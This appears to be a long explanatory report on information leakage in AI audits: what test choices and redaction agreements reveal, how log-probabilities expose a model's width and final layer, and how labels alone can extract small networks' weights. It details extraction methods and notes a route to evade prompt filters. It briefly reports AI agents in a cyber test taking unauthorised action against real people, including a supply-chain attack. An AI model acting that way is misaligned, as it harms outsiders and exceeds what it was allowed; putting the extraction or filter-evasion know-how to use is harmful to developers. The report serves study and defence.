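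Such a test can also leak its results through the list of tasks. Anyone who knows the rule for choosing tasks and sees them in order can work out every result except the last, since a harder task always follows a pass. The number of runs can also leak information. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops a test when the estimate is precise enough, so a reader who knew only the number of runs could guess whether the model's results had been consistent. The auditor can prevent both leaks by keeping the order and number of tasks secret, though under structured access the developer will see them anyway.

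### The choice of test as a message

A simple example shows how much a rival could learn from the choice of a harder test. Suppose a rival believes there is a 30% chance that a secret model has passed the easier of two hacking tests. It also knows that the auditor gives the harder test to 90% of the models that pass the easier one, and to 10% of those that fail. The rival then hears that the auditor is running the harder test. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model passed the easier one rises to

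0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

If the model did pass, the rival has learned about 1.4 bits by Macdonald and Kemp's measure without seeing any results. The rival might not need a leak from an employee, because a run on Zero Energy can last for days, and a host that knows how long each test usually takes could guess which one is running.

The auditor can remove this signal by giving every model the full set of tests, regardless of earlier results. Each run costs a few hundred dollars, so this would be affordable, but AISI would also use more staff time and expose its hardest tests more often. Testing on a published schedule, such as every three months, would also help because the timing of a test would then reveal nothing about the model.

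Several decisions by auditors and developers have revealed this kind of information. In April AISI announced that it would build defended ranges because undefended ones would soon be too easy to separate the best models, which showed that it expected rapid progress. The subjects of its ranges also show that the British government worries about threats such as attacks on industrial equipment and on companies with valuable research. AISI's repeat test of Mythos Preview in May revealed that Anthropic had a stronger version only a month after announcing the first.

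Another case followed an accident. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its later account describes a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In September, AISI published a new test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do something similar in simulations. The accident may have prompted the test, but the only evidence is the order of events. If AISI had kept the accident secret, the subject of the new test would have been a clue that something had happened.

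OpenAI revealed a result more directly in August 2026, when it announced that early test results for the unreleased Astra were strong enough that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety framework. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. A framework that requires stricter precautions above a threshold will often reveal something about a model's results, because outsiders may notice the precautions even if the developer doesn't disclose the score.

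None of these cases shows a rival inferring from a harder follow-up test that a model had passed an earlier one whose result was unpublished. The reasoning is sound, but how often it would work depends on whether rivals can learn which tests an auditor is running and what its habits are.

### Who decides what to publish

Under structured access an auditor usually knows much more than the public, so the publication agreement determines how much a rival can read. In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Evaluators are therefore to see this information and publish evidence and conclusions.

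Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without permission, but Anthropic may remove some passages. Six people from METR have the highest level, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, though they can't see the model's architecture, customer data or legally privileged material. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

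OpenAI made separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developer's control. The terms of Apollo's agreement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

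Critics think OpenAI kept too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can withhold information to protect its intellectual property and can choose which staff Apollo interviews. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees other than those OpenAI chooses.

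These restrictions protect some design secrets from dishonest evaluators, but they also leave honest evaluators with less evidence. Reuters cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that the information companies most want to protect is often relevant to a model's risks. When it is, no redaction rule can fully satisfy both the company and the evaluator.

Readers can also see from a redaction that something was removed, though this usually reveals little. After METR evaluated GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material it had removed, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and stated that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes a similar statement about four companies, except where it notes otherwise. METR (2026) also read Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged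 whether the cuts in the public version were reasonable, so readers learned how far to trust that version without learning what had been cut.

An evaluator reveals more when it says that a redaction did matter. If Apollo reported that it could not tell readers why it doubted OpenAI's ability to detect a certain kind of misbehaviour, a rival would learn that there was evidence of a weakness, and roughly where the weakness was. But if Apollo had to keep quiet about the redaction, readers might mistake an incomplete conclusion for a complete one, and regulators would find it hard to know what to ask for.

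### Secrecy and the need for a warning

The main reason to publish a result like Zero Energy's is to inform the people who run ordinary networks, who can't repeat the test because they don't have the models without safeguards. Haigh advised British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports Haigh's observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Managers are more likely to pay for urgent repairs if they can see the evidence behind the advice. Publication also helps voters and legislators check what developers say about their own models.

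The case for secrecy is that criminals and hostile states read the report too, and learn from it that the method works, what it costs and which company's model would be worth stealing. The report may also mislead readers. Haigh warned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, but more people hear about the headline result than the warning.

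Publishing this result seems the better choice. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks, OpenAI had already announced that it might be dangerously good at hacking, and Irregular had published its own tests. The report therefore added less to a rival's knowledge than it would have if the model had been secret, and it gave defenders a reason to act. AISI could still have revealed less by reporting only "under $1,000". Network owners would have learned that almost anyone could afford such an attack, and the report would not have shown how much OpenAI had improved between two versions, but researchers who track the trend would have lost a useful measurement.

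The balance is different for a model that nobody outside the developer knows about. The government could then warn network owners, without naming the model or the test, that attacks are about to become cheaper. It could also delay the full result, as long as the delay is short. If open models are 4 to 6 months behind, a result held back for six months would reach defenders about when attackers could download a model with the same abilities.

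## Recovering a model's hidden size from its output probabilities

An auditor with grey-box access may receive log-probabilities as well as a model's answers. In March 2024 two groups of researchers showed that an auditor can use log-probabilities to find a model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent the text so far. Developers often keep the width secret because it gives a rough idea of a model's size. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) measured the width of five commercial OpenAI models and recovered the final layer of two of them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) developed much the same method at the same time. Both groups only queried the API that OpenAI offered its customers.

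### Why token scores reveal the width

Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h, where d is the width. The final layer multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities:

scores = W · h

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Early LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Each list of 32,000 scores therefore depends on only a few thousand numbers.

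A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows what follows from this.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| sun | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| red | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| run | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 | −5 |

A rival sees only the three columns of scores. The third column is exactly twice the first minus the second, and the scores for any later prompt will also be a mixture of the first two columns. If a fourth prompt gives "cat" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 3, the only mixture that fits is the first column plus the second. The rival can then predict scores of 7, 5 and 2 for the other tokens without seeing them.

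The rank of a table is the number of columns needed to make all the others in this way, which is two here. The rank can't exceed the width, and it equals the width if the rival uses enough varied prompts and W has no redundant columns.

In a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore calculated the table's singular values, which measure how far the columns spread out in each of several perpendicular directions. The toy table's singular values are 14.9, 5.2 and 0. Rounding errors would make the last value tiny instead of zero. The width is the number of values before the sharpest proportional drop.

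Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, whose widths they could check. For Pythia-1.4B, the number of large singular values grew with each new prompt and stopped at 2,048, the model's width. For five of the six models they tested, the estimate differed from the true width by at most one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768. At its usual precision, that model makes almost no use of the other 11 directions.

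### Measuring commercial models

OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. A token's log-probability is its score minus a number that is the same for every token after a given prompt, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, which is enough to find the model's hidden size.

To see the other tokens, the researchers used logit bias, a setting that lets customers add a number to any token's score. They gave four tokens a large bias, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. They then subtracted the bias and compared each of the four with that first choice. Each query revealed four scores, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries per prompt.

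Measuring the width d takes far fewer queries than recovering the whole final layer, because the rival needs scores for only slightly more than d tokens. If the width is 4,096, the rival needs about 1,024 queries for each of slightly more than 4,096 prompts, or about 4.2 million in all, compared with about 100 million for the whole layer. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by making the model repeat one token many times, since each repetition gave them scores for a new, slightly longer prompt.

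| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct. At its request, the researchers didn't publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths. They recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 per weight, and then deleted the data. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix had a typical error of about 0.02 per weight in their tests on open models.

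Most models rescale the hidden vector just before the final layer. One common method, LayerNorm, also removes one of the vector's dimensions, and the same data showed whether a model uses it. When the researchers subtracted the average list of scores, the rank fell by one for models that use LayerNorm and stayed the same for models that use the main alternative. The test showed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm.

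Finlayson and colleagues spent less than $1,000 estimating the width of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they published the result. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They concluded that the width was probably 4,096, because designers tend to choose powers of two and because about 500 corrupted lists would account for the difference. Their reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 isn't a power of two.

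Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters. Finlayson and colleagues therefore guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token. They warned that the whole model could be much larger if it was a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network.

### What outsiders could not recover

Even a complete set of scores doesn't determine the final layer exactly. If the developer doubled every number in the hidden vector and halved every number in W, the scores would stay the same. The developer could also mix the d hidden numbers in any reversible way and adjust W to undo the mixing. An outsider therefore recovers W · G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can determine W exactly for a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. They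 suggested that there might be a way round this if the developer stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, because very few choices of G would then give permitted values for every weight. However, finding the right G is a very hard computation in general.

The outputs also contain some information about G. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that the rescaling step before the final layer forces a model's scores onto the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. An outsider who worked out the shape of that ellipse would remove roughly half of the unknowns in G. The researchers worked out the shape for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

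Log-probabilities also don't reveal a number that the model adds to every score. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered this number from rounding errors. A computer stores numbers above 32 less precisely than numbers just below it. Scores of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as scores of 29.875 and 27.875, but because of the rounding, adding a carefully chosen bias can make the model pick one token for the first pair and another for the second. This works even if the interface shows only the chosen token. Subtracting the highest score from every score before adding the bias stopped the leak in their tests.

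The method recovers only the final layer, which in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because those involve nonlinear steps that don't reduce to one matrix multiplication. They also knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. The scores don't directly show how many layers a model has, or what data and methods the developer used to train it.

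An auditor could use the leak to check which model a company is running. The set of all mixtures a model can produce is its signature. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a list of scores from one saved version of a small Pythia model fitted that version's signature but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. If a company's scores change but still fit the old signature, the company has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. An enclave's fingerprint identifies a model more reliably, but the signature works on an ordinary service if the auditor can get enough log-probabilities from it.

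### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. The researchers had pointed out that it was about ten times cheaper when a customer could use logit bias and see log-probabilities in the same query. A provider could therefore forbid that combination, or replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens.

Restricting log-probabilities slows the attack but doesn't necessarily prevent it, because a patient user can work out the scores from the chosen tokens alone. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would take 32 times as many queries. They added that once anyone has recovered and published a model's signature, everyone else can obtain new lists of scores with far fewer queries. By 2026 major providers had removed the queries used in the 2024 attack, according to Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (*Can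 Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, 2026).

Boyle and colleagues looked for a way to keep showing scores but add noise that hides the width. Several obvious kinds of noise failed:

- Adding the same noise to every list raises the rank by at most one.
- A rival can remove fresh random noise by repeating each prompt and averaging the results. In their tests this defence weakened at about 40 repetitions.
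- Multiplying each score by a random factor badly damaged the model's answers and still left the width visible.
- Sorting the noise to match the order of the scores preserves the model's choices, but the sorted noise reveals the width even without the scores.

Their solution computes the noise from the hidden vector and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated outputs doesn't remove it, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. The system first adjusts the scores so that the noise is less likely to change their order. In tests, this resisted every attack they tried and kept answer quality high. However, there is often less evidence for defences than for attacks. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies and found that researchers had tested defences on commercial services less than half as often as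 attacks.

A developer could also mislead a rival who measures the model's width from outside. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding extra dimensions filled with faint random noise. An outsider therefore can't be sure that the measured width is the real one.

### When only the top 20 are visible

Many interfaces show log-probabilities for only the top 5 or top 20 tokens. If a rival can't add a bias, this hides the hidden size quite well. Each new prompt gives the rival at most 20 numbers but also introduces a new hidden vector with d unknowns. If d is more than 20, almost any matrix the rival assumes can produce those numbers from some hidden vector. The rival also knows that every other token scored lower, but this rules out far fewer possibilities than the missing scores would.

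Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much a top-K list leaves unknown about the probabilities themselves. If the interface shows true probabilities, the hidden tokens simply share whatever is left. For a small Qwen model trained on mathematics, this averaged 17.6% with the top 20 visible. If the interface shows only relative scores, a rival doesn't know how much probability is left. In the worst case every hidden token scores as high as the lowest visible one, and the hidden share is then

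U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

V is the vocabulary size, K is the number of visible tokens, τ is the lowest visible score, and Z is the sum of e^score over the visible tokens. For the Qwen model, whose vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, U averaged 91% at K = 20.

These limits apply to one position in a text at a time and don't prevent copying. When Nie and colleagues trained copies of the model, those trained on its top-K scores recovered 12% of its added mathematical skill, those trained on its full scores recovered 56%, and those trained on its written answers recovered 96%.

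Even short lists of a model's top scores can reveal information about the prompt. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that handle both images and text and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that affect the answer, such as how blurred the image was. Longer lists of top scores also revealed the sphere's material and size, which the question hadn't mentioned, and something about the other objects. The researchers also simulated an interface limited to the top 20 scores.

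With more log-probabilities, an outsider can reconstruct a hidden prompt word for word. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the low-rank structure to compress each list of log-probabilities to about d numbers, then trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from a series of these compressed lists. The second model recovered 60% of a set of programming prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. An auditor who receives enough log-probabilities might recover the developer's hidden instructions. If an enclave sent log-probabilities to the developer, the developer might recover the auditor's secret questions.

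### Low rank across whole texts

The original argument concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar pattern over longer stretches of text. They built tables with a row for each opening and columns for the scores after many possible continuations. For a range of open models, low-rank tables approximated these tables well, which the final layer's width doesn't explain. The low-rank structure appeared early in training.

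They then used this structure to continue a prompt without sending it to the model. They expressed the prompt's row as a mixture of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, queried the model only on those, and combined the results into a coherent continuation. A user might therefore evade a developer's filter on dangerous prompts by getting a continuation of one without sending it. An audit that restricts which questions the auditor may ask has the same weakness if it releases full log-probabilities.

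*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can copy any model whose tables are close enough to low rank, if the algorithm can see the model's full scores after any text it chooses. A simplified version of the algorithm learned from a model with 8 million parameters and produced readable but odd children's stories.

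Real models don't yet meet the proof's conditions, which require the error of the approximation to fall quickly as its rank rises. In the open model tested, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, where d is now the rank of the approximation. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. The result is a reason to be careful with full scores, but nobody has used it to copy a commercial model.

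### When an audit needs log-probabilities

Some behaviour is too rare for an auditor to find by reading answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. An auditor who sees only text would need about 3 million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who can see the log-probability of each token in that answer can add them up to get the answer's probability in one pass. Log-probabilities also help an auditor search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because the auditor can see whether a small change to the prompt has made a harmful reply slightly more likely.

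An auditor who receives full log-probabilities can measure the model's hidden size with only a few prompts. The model produces a new list of scores for each token it writes, so ten answers of 500 tokens give 5,000 lists. That is enough to measure a hidden size of 4,096 if the hidden vectors are varied enough. The auditor can also use these lists to recover the final layer, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix G.

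The developer could release only the numbers that the test uses. For a multiple-choice exam, these might be the log-probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. A table with four columns has a rank of at most four, so it can't reveal a hidden size in the thousands, however many questions the auditor asks. The auditor would have to fix the letters beforehand. Otherwise, they could repeat the same prompts with different tokens and gradually fill in the columns for the rest of the vocabulary.

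The enclave could instead compute the test from the full log-probabilities and release only a score. A correctly computed score reveals almost nothing about the width, but a dishonest auditor could write grading code that encodes the width in the score. If the width is a multiple of 128 between 1,024 and 16,384, it has only 121 possible values. Identifying one takes less than 7 bits, and a score out of 500 can carry roughly 9, so a single false score could reveal the width exactly.

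The final layer is much better protected than the width. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has about 410 million weights. If each weight takes 16 bits and each run returns a 9-bit score, sending them all out would take about 730 million runs. Limiting the output size is therefore enough to protect the final layer, but the developer also has to check the grading code to protect the width.

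Computing the score inside the enclave also lets the test use the exact log-probabilities, with no added noise. The noise that hides the width from a customer could spoil an auditor's estimate of a one-in-a-million event.

### The dispute over black-box access

A developer could avoid these risks by letting auditors see only the model's answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this black-box access is the least an auditor needs. Such access gives direct evidence about the system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper treats access to log-probabilities as a separate level and leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

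Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious audits need much more than a model's outputs. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and may miss a failure that a rare phrase triggers. Methods that use gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would affect the output, find such failures more efficiently. Retraining the model on a few examples can expose a dangerous skill that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Log-probabilities allow neither gradient methods nor retraining, although they help with some searches for failures.

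They also argue that access to a model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Sample conversations can reveal this behavior but can't rule it out. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers this way.

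Developers object that such access could expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that the auditor can run these tests without taking the weights away. The auditor could develop the tests on a mock model, as in the Gemini pilot. An enclave could run the classifier test too and release only the classifier's accuracy. The auditor would get better evidence than from thousands of ordinary answers, and the developer would disclose less than it does by showing full log-probabilities.

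This reply is convincing when the auditor knows in advance what to measure, but less so for exploratory work, where the auditor must see one result before choosing the next test and each intermediate result is another output that could leak. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct weights, and they describe a flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. For exploratory work, they suggest that auditors use a secure room at the developer's site, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. The weights would stay on the premises, but the auditor would leave with knowledge of the model's internals. Confidentiality agreements would have to protect that knowledge, as they already do when the developer's own employees leave.

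## Attacks that see only a model's labels

A developer who hides a model's log-probabilities may still let an auditor see its final choices, such as the letter it picks in a multiple-choice exam. Researchers call this label-only access. An audit that releases one verdict per question reveals a similar amount of information. Cryptographers have used labels alone to recover the weights of small image classifiers, and privacy researchers have used them to guess whether an item was in a model's training data.

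### How labels expose a small network

The classifiers in the weight-recovery experiments consist of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant. It passes the total on to the next layer if the total is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. The boundary between two labels is flat as long as no neuron switches between passing on its total and passing on zero, and it usually bends where one does.

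Suppose a network has three inputs, x, y and z, and only one neuron. It answers "dog" whenever

y > 1 + max(0, x + 2z − 4)

and "car" otherwise. When x + 2z is less than 4, the neuron is off and the boundary is flat at y = 1. Beyond that the boundary slopes upwards. A rival who doesn't know the formula might find one bend at x = 4, z = 0 and another at x = 2, z = 1. Both lie on the line x + 2z = 4, so the neuron gives z twice as much weight as x.

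Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, extended this idea to networks with many neurons and several layers. Their attack has six steps:

1. Take two inputs with different labels, query the point halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. Forty queries locate the boundary to about one part in a trillion.
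2. Move along the boundary until it bends.
3. Measure the boundary's slope on each side of the bend by nudging one input at a time and searching for the boundary again.
4. Collect many bends and group those that belong to the same neuron. Together they show the neuron's weights, except for their overall scale and sign.
5. Work out the sign, which determines on which side of the bend the neuron is on.
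6. Use the recovered layer to calculate what the next layer receives, and repeat the process there.

The missing scale does not matter, because doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every label unchanged. Most of the queries are used to measure slopes. For an image of 784 pixels, the attack needs 784 searches on each side of a bend. At forty queries per search, that is about 63,000 queries for one bend.

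### From four neurons to a million weights

Before 2024, researchers could recover a network's weights only if they saw its exact output scores, and several had suggested hiding the scores as a defence. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong et al., 2024) showed that this defence could fail. The attack worked only on networks that choose between two labels. The number of queries doubled with each additional neuron and the computing time grew even faster, so the networks in the paper had at most four neurons. Some untrained networks with random weights still had about 100,000 weights, because they took tens of thousands of numbers as input.

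Carlini and his co-authors argued later that year that the work an attack requires need only grow polynomially, or roughly as a fixed power of the network's size. They tested their attack on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right 52% of the time. It had 935,370 weights and constants, and 832 neurons in four hidden layers, which sit between the input and the final scores. The earlier attack would have needed about 2^256 steps on this network, far more than any computer could carry out.

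However, the experiment used more than the model's labels. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the same paper, says the researchers assumed they knew all the earlier layers perfectly when they attacked each new one. They also calculated the boundary's slopes from inside the network and left out the time needed to group the bends. A simple grouping method, comparing a million bends with one another, would have taken weeks. The experiment was good evidence that the individual steps work, but it didn't show that an outsider could carry out the whole attack.

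### The dispute over depth

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025), Ito, Miura and Todo questioned whether the attack scales polynomially. They pointed out that it can recover a neuron only if it finds inputs that switch the neuron on and off. Some neurons are on for practically every input. Carlini's group had described such neurons as rare.

Ito and his co-authors trained 20-layer networks and fed them random inputs. They identified the neuron in each layer that switched least often, and its chance of switching fell exponentially with depth. They then searched for a million bends and found that each neuron's share was proportional to how often it switched. If a neuron is off for one random input in a million, two random inputs will put it in different states only about twice in a million tries, so its bends are extremely rare. By this argument,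 an attacker who wants to find a bend for every neuron needs exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper.

Skipping a neuron that is always off does no harm because it contributes nothing, but skipping one that is always on distorts the estimated weights of the next layer. In experiments on the tenth layer, collecting more bends reduced this error at first but could not remove it.

The same paper offers a way round the problem. A neuron that is nearly always on usually passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so its effect merges with the weights of the next layer. The attacker can recover the combined effect from bends in the next layer, which are easier to find. The copy then gives the same answers as the original whenever the neuron is on.

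Carlini's group replied in 2026 with a demonstration that used only labels throughout. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the target was an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, which had not been trained on data. Its designers had chosen the weights at right angles to one another and adjusted the constants so that each neuron was on about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find.

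Ito and colleagues then attacked networks they had trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They found the signs with a new method that reuses the bends already collected. In a separate test on a wider network, with exact information about the bends and earlier layers, the new method recovered 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per neuron, whereas the older method needs between 100 and 1,000.

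| Training images | Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were off for at least 99% of random inputs. With each neuron's weights scaled to length 1, the largest error was less than 0.00001. The last column shows how often the copy and the original agreed on 100,000 inputs of random noise, not on real digits or clothes.

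Each of these networks has only about 14,000 weights and constants. Two more layers raised the number of queries twentyfold, but the researchers had decided to collect 20,000 bends for the shallower networks and 400,000 for the deeper ones, so the counts don't show the fewest queries needed. The increase is consistent with the warning about depth but doesn't prove that the growth is exponential.

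Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing time more than the number of queries. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, they found a faster way to group bends and tested it on a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered weights but not their signs. The first layer took 21 million queries and about three minutes. The second took 1.8 billion queries and a little over four hours, compared with the two months they estimated the older method would have needed. They stopped the third layer after 26 of its 64 neurons, using 4.9 billion queries. The largest error in any weight was about 1 in 70 billion.

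They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an old digit-reading network, with 2.1 billion queries. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights all over an image. In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) copied several small convolutional networks from their labels, and report that the copies always gave the same predictions as the originals.

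Hiding the scores therefore no longer protects a small classifier that answers unlimited queries. For deep trained networks, nobody has yet shown in an experiment that the resources an attack needs grow only polynomially.

### Why a fixed test suite blocks the attack

In all of these attacks, the attacker chooses exact numerical inputs. The attacker changes a single pixel by a tiny amount, sees whether the label changes, and uses the result to choose the next input. A fixed test suite doesn't allow this. Its 500 or 1,000 questions are scattered among all possible inputs, so almost none will lie close enough to a boundary to reveal a bend in it. Even if one did, the auditor could not follow up with a nearby query.

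Language models are also hard to attack this way because a prompt consists of whole tokens. An attacker can replace "cat" with "dog" but can't move a millionth of the way from one to the other. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ones that switch sharply, so their boundaries may not have clear bends. None of the experiments described here recovered weights from a language model.

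The risk is greater when an audit lets the auditor submit any numbers to a small classifier, such as one that reads medical scans. Even then, at 1,000 queries a second, 5.3 billion queries would take about two months and 106 billion more than three years. A query budget like those that limit yes-or-no audits would stop the attack almost at once. The developer could also accept only ordinary image files, which store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A search along one pixel would then end after eight steps, probably much too early to measure a slope accurately.

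Most of the attacks also assume the attacker already knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. In an audit, the developer may want to keep these numbers secret.

### How many answers the weights would take

Attacks on large models face a limit that doesn't depend on the method. Chen and colleagues treat a network's weights like a secret key, so m 64-bit weights make a key of 64m bits. By this measure, the Cambridge prototype's 8-billion-parameter model, at 4 bits per parameter, has a key of 32 billion bits.

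Suppose a rival receives N verdicts of one bit each. There are 2^N possible sequences of verdicts, and the rival's method, however clever, ends in one guess for each sequence. It can therefore lead to at most 2^N different guesses. If all 2^32,000,000,000 possible sets of weights were equally likely beforehand, the chance of guessing the right one would be at most

2^N / 2^32,000,000,000

A rival who sees only one-bit verdicts therefore needs at least 32 billion of them to recover arbitrary weights of this size. With ten fewer, the chance of success is below 1 in 1,000. This limit holds even if the rival chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

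Collecting 32 billion answers at one per second would take about 1,000 years. If each answer is one of four letters, it carries up to 2 bits, and the minimum falls to 16 billion answers. The Cambridge prototype asked 1,500 questions, so even if it had published a separate verdict on each one, a rival would need more than 20 million such audits.

Real attacks use far more answers than this minimum. The digit-reading network with four hidden layers has 13,546 weights and constants, or about 870,000 bits at 64 bits each. Each answer is one of ten labels and carries at most 3.3 bits, so about 260,000 answers could in principle be enough. The attack used about 20,000 times as many, and it recovered the weights less precisely than 64 bits would allow.

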